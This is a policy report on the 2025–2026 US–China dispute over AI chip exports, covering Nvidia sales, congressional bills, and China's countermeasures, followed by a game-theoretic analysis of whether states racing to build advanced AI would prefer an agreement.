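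The two camps also define winning differently. Huang measures success by the share of the world's AI that runs on American technology. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing at which Huang testified by saying that the race was "not simply about market share" and concerned "preserving our sovereignty and dominance for generations to come" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This is close to the survival claim. On Scott's view, China would have won if it trained the best model on Nvidia chips, however much Nvidia had earned from it.

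Evidence can help show whether market share brings power, though it can't settle what should count as winning the AI race. A supplier has power over a customer who can't easily go elsewhere, and uses it by threatening to stop deliveries. Washington stopped H20 deliveries in April 2025, then allowed them to resume three months later. Any sensible customer would have concluded that it needed another source. Lutnick's remark about addiction also angered Chinese officials, who soon told developers not to buy the H20.

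Huang and Amodei disagree about whether selling chips to China delays its own chipmaking. Huang says bans push China to build up its own industry. Amodei says China will build one whatever America does, that this will take many years, and that selling China chips in the meantime gives it "a big boost".

The licence requests suggest that Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so sales from abroad would mostly have added to China's compute. Each Nvidia sale would take an order from Huawei, and some money from its research, only if Huawei's factories could make more than Chinese companies want to buy. Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips in about six months, nearly twice the 1.9 million Huawei chips that CSIS had projected for the whole country by the end of 2025. Some of those requests were probably speculative, but the difference is large.

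The sellers' argument about software is stronger. Even if Huawei sells every chip it makes, programmers who can get Nvidia's chips have less reason to learn Huawei's tools, and without those programmers Huawei's next chips will be harder to use. Beijing seems to take this seriously. When it discouraged purchases of the H20, Bessent said this showed that the Chinese "are worried about the Nvidia chips becoming the standard in China". He may well have been right, but a government that sees this risk can restrict its companies' purchases. By January 2026 Sacks himself said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a note in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Beijing can let in as many American chips as it needs and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei, which would give China the compute with much less dependence on Nvidia.

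Phenomenal World makes a different argument against denying chips to China. In its view, either the export controls worked, and DeepSeek's success showed that China can innovate without American chips, or they failed and DeepSeek got the chips anyway. This leaves out the possibility that the controls slowed DeepSeek down, as its founder's complaints about the ban suggest.

The United States could also sell chips while withholding the machines that make them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's lead. Doing both would be the most consistent form of the sellers' policy, because Huawei could not expand quickly even if Beijing guaranteed it customers. But it would still give China more compute in the years before its factories caught up, which Amodei objects to.

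### The dispute of autumn 2026

Suspicions about Megaspeed made the administration's internal disagreement public. The Singapore company had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's products. On 13 November 2026, Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on an export blacklist for months. "Commerce has the pen," he added, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick over Nvidia*. The White House had said the day before that Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

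Bessent also said he was frustrated because Trump had made it clear that China should not get any Nvidia chips "above A100s", according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay in blacklisting Nvidia*. By then the administration had approved hundreds of thousands of H200s, which have about three times the A100's TPP. Either Bessent misspoke or senior officials disagreed about what the president's policy was.

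Three days later BIS issued its remote-access rule, which it said was "written by and at the direction of" Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

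Huang had resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the spying allegations. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, under pressure from Trump. At the December hearing he acknowledged that smugglers had got Nvidia chips into China but said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies any violation. The episode weakened the best-known advocate of legal H200 sales, but it has little bearing on whether those sales are wise, since smuggling is a failure to enforce a ban.

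Trump meanwhile kept to a position between the two camps. On 19 November, in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit, he said he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China "in two years or three years", once something better had replaced them (The Straits Times, *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*). This is the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned in 2022, which lets China buy chips that America has already replaced. A year earlier, Bessent had suggested that Blackwell sales might be possible in 12 or 24 months, or by November 2027 at the latest. Trump's answer put them in late 2028 at the earliest, shortly before his term ends.

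### The bills in Congress

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have required companies to offer AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Support for restrictions grew after the H200 decision. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to require licences for certain chip exports, despite opposition from within the White House, according to Mollenkamp's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

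By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills into the new defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling chips of Blackwell quality to China and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Eastland gives the length of the sales ban as at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated draft with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips.
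- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced chips after export. Nvidia and other companies had called this untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to use its own location software.
- The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Negotiators softened it, so companies like ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

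None of the three was law yet. Both chambers still had to pass the defence package, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. An 18-month ban would end around the middle of 2028, before the earliest date Trump gave for Blackwell sales, so it would hardly constrain his plans for those chips. As reported, the bill would also leave the H200 to case-by-case review.

On 3 December, Scott gave the bills the last approval they needed, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Both men said at the hearing that America had to win, and both treated chips as central to winning. That shared belief helps explain why chip sales were in a defence bill. But the senators could not use it to work out whether 150,000 H200s for Tencent would help America or China. That depends on how soon powerful AI arrives and on what Chinese factories can make in the meantime.

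## How China reads the race and responds

American officials present chip controls and military AI as protection against China. Officials in Beijing see a richer country with better chips trying to keep China behind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how two states that only want to be safe can frighten each other into arming.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, what one state does to feel safe makes another feel less safe and respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain thought it was meant for use against Britain. The British were partly right, according to Jervis, but they often overlooked the threat their own ships posed to Germany.

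The security dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence. Suppose a country spends $100 million on forces that could attack its neighbour. If the neighbour can restore its safety with $50 million of defences, and each later reply is also half the size of the one before, the two countries together never spend more than $200 million. If each reply has to be a fifth larger than the one before, spending grows until one side runs out of money. When attack is easier, both sides also have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

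The security dilemma is also worse when defensive steps look like offensive ones. A country that builds only forts poses little threat, because forts can't be used to invade. Most weapons are more ambiguous. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at".

Jervis thought fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma most strongly, and that the worst thing a state could lose through exploitation was its sovereignty. According to the survival claim, the country that comes second in AI will lose exactly that, so a government that believes the claim will think it too dangerous to wait and see what its rival does. Supporters of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb reasoned the same way: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes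 all but certain." Their opponents thought America had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead.

Leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which may be greater than the real one. Bismarck's quick victories convinced European governments that attack had the advantage. Before 1914 they spent heavily on arms and prepared to move first, but their armies got stuck in trenches. A mistaken belief that AI will be decisive could do similar damage.

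### Do AI and chips fit?

Jervis treats nuclear deterrence as equivalent to a strong defence. By that reasoning, as long as deterrence holds between the United States and China, attack has no advantage over defence where survival is most at stake. It is less clear which has the advantage in hacking, because a model like Mythos can help a company repair its software or help an intruder break into it, and much depends on who gets the model first. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency, the main American electronic spying agency, was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

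AI fits the second condition much better. The same chips can train a translation model or a hacking model, and nobody can tell which by looking at the data centre. Jervis hoped that an aggressor would have to build visibly offensive weapons first, which would give its neighbours time to react. A data centre gives little such warning. Export controls have a similar problem, because American officials may want to slow China's army, but the chips they withhold would also have gone to shops, hospitals and universities. The November 2026 rule's exemption for recommendation systems is a small attempt to separate civilian from military uses.

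The United States and China probably still have a strong defence against conquest, but neither can easily show that its AI programme is defensive. States in this position alarm each other, though neither has to strike first. The claim that national survival depends on leading in AI makes their position look much worse. A Chinese leader who accepted it would have even more reason to panic than an American one, because China is behind.

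Jervis also warned against seeing the dilemma everywhere. Britain treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, a mistake that helped lead to the Second World War. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China's goals fundamentally conflict with America's, and cites Chinese planning for an invasion of Taiwan. A government that wants to take territory is seeking more than reassurance. But China could threaten Taiwan and still be building its own chips mainly because it fears losing access to foreign ones.

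### What Beijing hears

Chinese leaders mostly describe American policy as an attempt to keep AI for a few countries. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game", according to Sobhan's *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025). He also complained that chip shortages were holding back innovation, according to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*. At the same conference a year later, Xi Jinping objected to the "overstretching" of national security and said AI "should not be a solo performance by any single country", according to Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). Both leaders complained that Washington is denying China the means to develop, but neither described coming second in AI as the end of the Chinese state, at least in the passages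 that foreign reporters quoted.

This complaint draws on older grievances. According to openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind*, Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology recalled the Opium Wars, which Britain fought in the nineteenth century after China tried to stop the opium trade. The article adds that Chinese people see the founders of Huawei and DeepSeek as defenders of national pride.

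State media sometimes reject the idea of a technology race altogether. A Chinese expert quoted by the Global Times (2025), a Communist Party newspaper, called the rivalry a contest of visions, won by the country whose path of development appeals to the rest of the world. This view is flattering to China, which has weaker chips but popular open models, but it also describes a contest that a country could lose and still survive.

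CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that treating technology too much as a security issue deepens mistrust and fragments research. It also warns that governments could mistake an AI system's malfunction for a deliberate attack. A text from Fudan University in Shanghai presents a White House memorandum as a sign of continuing pressure in Washington for tighter chip controls. The memorandum accuses Chinese actors of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Fudan text treats the copying as an allegation.

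Some in China also suspect that American AI companies serve the state. *MAD problem*, a 2026 magazine article, reports fears that American laboratories use safety concerns to control how AI develops, and that requests to share safety data are a ruse to steal secrets. The Cairo Review article explains why such suspicions might spread. Anthropic argues both that advanced AI needs strict safety rules and that America should keep a decisive lead over China. The more dangerous the company says AI is, the stronger the case for denying the technology to China, and the more its safety advice sounds like American strategy. The NSA's reported use of Mythos makes this reading easier to believe. But the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain in the same year, which is evidence against the idea that the company serves the state.

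American talk of an AI race can also weaken people in China who want safeguards. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the July 2025 conference when the White House published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting pointed to the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for Chinese people advocating safety guardrails. This is one unnamed person's view, and it was a convenient thing to tell an American, but it is plausible because officials who want to move faster can quote the plan against colleagues who want more testing.

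The effect on Chinese policy seems limited so far. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that over the past four years China has introduced the world's most extensive AI regulations, which require models to be registered and tested. The early rules mainly protected the Party's control of information, and research on the dangers of frontier models is newer in China than in America. The people the Action Plan hurt may therefore be those who worry about losing control of AI, a concern that has less support inside the state than censorship does.

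### Money for chips

Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with 138.7 billion yuan. The following year, its "Made in China 2025" plan called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025. A second fund, with about 204 billion yuan, followed in 2019. All three came years before the American chip rule of October 2022. Beijing set up a third fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), in May 2024.

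Beijing's three chip funds were created about five years apart, which suggests that the third would have come even without American controls. The regular timing is less helpful in explaining the third fund's size. It was 69% larger than the second, which was 47% larger than the first. American controls may account for some of the faster growth, but the comparison is rough because the funds pay for the whole chip industry and their totals exclude local subsidies and bank loans. The second fund was also subject to American influence, since Washington had put Huawei on its trade blacklist five months earlier.

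### Telling companies not to buy Nvidia

China later pressed companies to avoid Nvidia. Chinese regulators reportedly began discouraging purchases of the H20 in September 2024. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors. In September 2025, the regulator reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

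Lutnick's insult can't have started this policy, because he made it in July 2025, ten months after the first reports of pressure, though it may have made the pressure harsher. The security complaint also had some basis in American politics, since members of Congress were proposing to make exported chips report their location. The Americans gave Beijing a reason to switch from Nvidia, but Huawei's progress also helps explain the timing. In 2020, Beijing could not have told its companies to give up Nvidia without crippling them. By 2025, Huawei had made switching less painful, and Beijing had a domestic supplier to protect.

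### Rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, which gives it leverage like America's over chips. It has used this leverage before, when shipments to Japan stopped during a territorial dispute in 2010. In 2020 it passed a general export-control law.

China's recent export controls have closely followed American actions. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, one day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began to require licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. On 29 September Washington extended its blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it. On 9 October China added five more rare earths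 to its controls and claimed authority over some foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each side suspended its newest rule for a year.

American measures prompted China's rare earth controls more directly than they prompted its chip funds. Beijing already had the means to restrict exports, but it timed the restrictions to respond to Washington. However, the April controls responded to tariffs that Trump imposed on most of the world, so AI explains only part of this dispute. The two governments have since begun bargaining over it. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) listed assurances on rare earths among Trump's likely aims for his May visit to Beijing, and looser technology controls among China's.

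### Why China distrusts arms control

China's doubts about arms control are older than AI. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, Beijing in 1963 called the treaty that banned most nuclear tests a "big fraud" meant to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. China had an obvious reason to object, since it would not test its first bomb until the next year. It joined more international agreements after Mao's death in 1976 but kept its arsenal secret, because a small force is safer when nobody knows where it is.

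In The Diplomat's *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020), Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist then working in Beijing, said Chinese strategists saw arms control as a tool the stronger party uses to undermine the weaker. He also said they were largely unfamiliar with the idea that it could make both sides safer, and that the bureaucracy lacked the expertise to draft concrete proposals. At the time, Beijing was refusing to join American–Russian nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal was much smaller.

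McGuire, who led American policy on AI talks with China under Biden, finds the same attitude in the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that leading military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He quotes hardly anything, so it is hard to judge how common these views are, but his account agrees with what Zhao says from a more sympathetic position.

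McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so he thinks Beijing could object to limits on AI just as it objects to limits on warheads. At the official AI talks in Geneva in 2024, he says, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also thinks Chinese leaders lack the experience of a near-disaster like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow signed their first hotline and test-ban agreements nine months after that crisis.

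McGuire wants to widen America's lead until China has more to gain from limits on both sides. The Soviet Union signed the 1963 agreements while it was behind in warheads, so a weaker power can accept limits. But by his own account, Chinese strategists already see agreements with a stronger power as traps, and a wider gap could reinforce that belief.

### What China has proposed

Chinese statements on AI are often much more favourable to international rules than this history suggests. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that the world had to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and prevent risks beyond human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects this and later statements. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence,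 so it has reason to choose encouraging statements, but the ones it collects are official and have continued for three years.

China also made a specific commitment with the United States in November 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call this the most significant result of the two countries' AI talks up to then. It shows that Beijing will accept a rule on military AI from a stronger rival, at least when the rule binds both sides equally and neither has much to gain by breaking it. McGuire thinks no other military use of AI meets these conditions. China Books Review's *Before parity* is more hopeful and suggests extending the principle of human control to biological threats that AI makes worse.

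At the World AI Conference in July 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. The conference also released a governance plan that Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes as detailed on safety but unclear on implementation. A year later the organisation, called WAICO, had 29 founding signatories and a headquarters in Shanghai, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. No major Western democracy joined. WAICO's main work is to help developing countries build infrastructure and skills, so membership doesn't require China to limit its own models.

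This pattern also appears in China's first separate white paper on arms control in two decades, which covers AI. Mokry (2026), in *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, reads it as a bid to shape future rules more than to take part in traditional reductions. China tends to support broad principles and multilateral bodies, and to resist limits negotiated one-to-one with a stronger United States. That is consistent with self-interest, since a country that is behind gains from rules that restrain the leader and from forums where the leader is easily outvoted. The hawkish National Institute for Public Policy says China strongly prefers international arms control on AI, while McGuire says China is not very willing to make serious commitments. Both could be right if they mean different kinds of agreement.

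The proposals can be self-interested and still be serious. China-US Focus says Chinese observers often think cooperation on sensitive technology carries more risk than benefit, but that AI is changing this view because an accident could spread across borders. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua, makes a similar case in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), however, thinks Beijing backed a national AI safety body mainly to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority remained economic growth. An offer from China to let outsiders inspect its most capable models would be better evidence of commitment.

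### Would China have sought self-reliance anyway?

Defenders of the controls can reply that America caused none of this, because Beijing wanted independence in chips long before anyone in Washington spoke of an AI race. They are right about the direction of Chinese policy. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025), which favours a deal with China, also says that China had spent a decade investing heavily in its own chip supply. Chinese policy responds to China's own successes too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces a new confidence among China's leaders to DeepSeek's R1 model, which followed a period when ChatGPT had made China look behind.

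The reply is less convincing about Chinese companies. Beijing had wanted them to buy domestic chips for years, but they kept buying Nvidia's because the chips were better. The export controls gave them a commercial reason to switch. Without the controls, China would probably have moved towards self-reliance in chips more slowly.

American rules seem to have shaped China's response more than American rhetoric has. China's countermeasures are mostly responses to licences, blacklists and tariffs, and would probably look much the same if Washington had presented those restrictions as ordinary trade policy. The rhetoric may matter more in future. Brundage and Werner warn that if the Party came to see American AI as a threat to its rule, it could merge China's laboratories into a national champion, cut corners on safety or even move sooner against Taiwan. They did not think the Party saw American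 AI that way in April 2025, and China's response since then still looks more like industrial policy than a fight for survival.

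## How survival stakes change the choice between racing and restraint

A government that thinks second place in AI would end its independence may still prefer an agreement to a race if it thinks the race is dangerous enough. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show roughly how dangerous the race would have to be. Nobody has measured the numbers that go into the models, so the results depend on guesses. But the models help separate beliefs about how bad losing would be from beliefs about how risky racing is, which people often confuse.

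### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus *s* wins, and its *s* is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. The survival claim is effectively that *e* is near 1. Someone who thinks AI leadership mainly brings wealth should choose a value near 0, because a country that buys its AI from the winner is far better off than one that suffers a catastrophe.

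Armstrong and colleagues leave aside values of *e* above 1, which would describe people who prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Even people facing a terrible rival may have an *e* below 1. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb, on the fear that the first test might destroy the earth's atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

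Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, so a high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose one of *n* equally careful teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely by ε to end in disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

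*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to 1 or more, everyone stays fully safe. With two teams and μ = 1, both stay fully safe at an enmity of 0.5, but at an enmity of 1 each gives up half its safety, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Increasing the number of teams to five raises that chance to 80%.

In most cases, the risk of disaster rises when teams have more information about skill. For two teams with μ = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, the paper's formulas give no risk if nobody knows anyone's skill, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to 19% and 23%.

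There are exceptions. Full information can be safer than letting each team know only its own skill when skill matters little and enmity is low. More teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then probably skilled enough not to need shortcuts.

In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described real researchers as close to the no-information case, since no one could say how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That is less true now that companies publish test scores and can see roughly who is ahead. The full-information case seems to fit better today, and it tends to be the most dangerous when enmity is high.

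### An agreement between two states

The teams in that model never make an agreement. The following example, with numbers invented for this report, shows how enmity affects one. Two equally matched states can agree to develop AI slowly. As before, a state values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The chance of disaster is *r* in a race and *d* = 0.02 if both keep the agreement. If both race or both keep the agreement, each wins half the time. A state that cheats undetected always wins, but the chance of disaster is then *r*, as in a race.

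If both states keep the agreement, each can expect a payoff of (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*/2), where 1 − *e*/2 is the average of winning and losing safely. If both race, each can expect (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*/2). If only one cheats, it can expect 1 − *r* and the other can expect (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*).

| What happens | *e* = 0.2, *r* = 0.2 | *e* = 1, *r* = 0.2 | *e* = 1, *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 0.882 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
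| Both race | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The state cheats alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| The rival cheats alone | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest acceptable chance that the rival cheats | 67% | 18% | 59% |

When enmity and risk are both 0.2, a state that trusts its rival to keep the agreement does better by keeping it too (0.882) than by cheating (0.80). If it expects the rival to race, it does better by racing (0.72) than by showing restraint (0.64). Each state therefore wants to match the other's choice, and both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. This is a trust game, also called a trust dilemma or a coordination game in some of the literature.

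If the enmity rises to 1 and nothing else changes, cheating on a faithful rival is worth 0.80, against 0.49 for keeping the agreement. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.40 and holding back is worth nothing. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.40 when they could have had 0.49, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A greater fear of losing creates this dilemma even though the technology is no more dangerous than before. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the common argument "if we don't build it, they will" has this structure, and disputes it.

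If the race becomes much more dangerous, with *r* = 0.6, cheating is worth only 0.40 and keeping the agreement is best again. Both states still think losing would be fatal, but they hold back because winning a race would probably kill them too.

The percentages in the table come from comparing an agreement with an open race. Let *q* be the chance that the rival cheats. A state that signs and keeps its word can expect the value of a kept agreement with probability 1 − *q* and the value of betrayal with probability *q*. Without an agreement both states race. Signing is better as long as *q* is below

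*q*\* = (*r* − *d*)(1 − *e*/2) / [(*r* − *d*)(1 − *e*/2) + (1 − *r*)*e*/2]

The numerator is what a state gains from a kept agreement compared with an open race. The last term in the denominator is what a state loses, compared with an open race, when its rival breaks the agreement. Greater enmity shrinks the gain and increases the loss, so a state can tolerate less doubt about its rival. A more dangerous race has the opposite effect, so a state can tolerate more doubt.

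These figures apply to the decision whether to sign. A state that could cheat in secret would abandon restraint at a lower chance of betrayal, 51% when *e* and *r* are both 0.2 and 31% when *e* = 1 and *r* = 0.6. With *e* = 1 and *r* = 0.2, it would cheat even if it were certain that the rival would comply. The 18% threshold therefore applies only to a state that can't or won't cheat, and such a state needs inspections good enough to lower its estimate of the chance of betrayal to 18%.

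An agreement can fail even when enmity is well below 1. A government gains by cheating on a rival that keeps the agreement whenever *e* is greater than 2(*r* − *d*)/(1 − *d*), which is 0.37 when *r* = 0.2. If *e* = 1, keeping the agreement is best only when *r* is above 0.51. So a government that fully accepts the survival claim, and could cheat without being caught, has a selfish reason to keep the agreement only if it thinks a race is more likely than not to end in disaster. If it would much rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, and *e* reaches 2, no level of risk gives it a selfish reason to keep the agreement.

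One such government is also enough to start a race. Suppose *r* is 0.2, Washington's enmity is 1 and Beijing's is 0.2. Washington would cheat whatever Beijing did. Beijing would rather keep the agreement, but if it understands how Washington sees things, it will race too, because holding back alone is worse. Chinese leaders may therefore have to race even if they don't share the American belief that second place is fatal.

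### Is the race dangerous enough?

Katzke and Futerman accept the survival claim for the sake of argument and try to show that a race would still be self-defeating. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about their own survival. They describe three dangers a state would have to overcome to win the race.

A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the leader finished its AI project. The rival might prefer to steal the technology, but then the leader would lose much of its lead. Preventing theft would protect that lead but make an attack more likely. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*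 adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

If the project survives that, its makers could lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman don't say how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely if superintelligence does bring a decisive advantage, because that would require a very sudden jump in ability, with little time to develop new methods of control. Even if the makers keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country, so an American victory could end American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

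In the illustration, all of this raises *r*. If the three dangers were independent and each had a 20% chance, the total would be 49%, just short of the 51% that makes restraint the better choice at *e* = 1. At 25% each, the total would be 58%. The argument can therefore succeed even if no single danger is overwhelming, though a 25% chance for each of the three is still a lot to establish.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Their payoff table, read so that it agrees with their text, gives each state 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only the rival races. In the illustration above, *e* = 1 and a race risk of about 90% give the same proportions. With these payoffs, a state could sign an agreement even if the chance that the rival would cheat were close to 90%, which fits their view that verification could be "far from perfect". A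 state that put the race risk at 60% would need much more reassurance, and one that put it at 20% would face a prisoner's dilemma.

They also say that a "non-negligible" chance of war, lost control or political upheaval would be enough for both countries to prefer not to build superintelligence. This seems too quick, because both states can prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing and still prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, as they do when *e* = 1 and *r* = 0.2. In a trust dilemma, each state must also prefer mutual restraint to winning alone.

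Their case for racing without an agreement is easier to accept. Suppose the United States gives itself a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it should build, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% one. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would make restraint the better choice.

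A model from the research organisation RAND gives a similar threshold. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a shared cost *c* if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

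(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game when *c* is larger. If the loser gets almost nothing and the slower country almost never wins, the shared cost has to exceed about half the value of winning before restraint becomes stable. This isn't independent support for the 51% figure, because both models let a cheat turn an even chance of victory into a near certainty. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also suggests that cumulative dangers such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

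Unlike the one-off models, Abraham and colleagues' model has countries invest in AI year after year, so a country that catches its rival cheating can race from then on. This threat matters only if there are future returns to lose. If the chance that AGI will *not* arrive in a given round is *p*, the countries can expect *p*/(1 − *p*) more rounds of ordinary returns first, which is nine rounds if *p* = 0.9 but only one if *p* = 0.5. The belief that AGI is imminent, which is the first premise of the survival argument, therefore makes cooperation harder as well as making the race seem urgent. The threat also assumes that ordinary returns are better when both countries develop slowly, which may not be true for companies with products to sell.

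### When one state is behind

The illustration gives both states an equal chance of winning under the agreement, which is a favorable assumption for an agreement between the United States and China. Suppose instead that *e* = 1 and the leader would win 80% of the time if both complied. The leader would then prefer restraint to cheating whenever the race's risk was above 22%. The laggard would prefer restraint only if the risk was above 80%, so an agreement that preserves the leader's advantage gives the laggard little reason to comply.

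Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the argument that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. On the same account, the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

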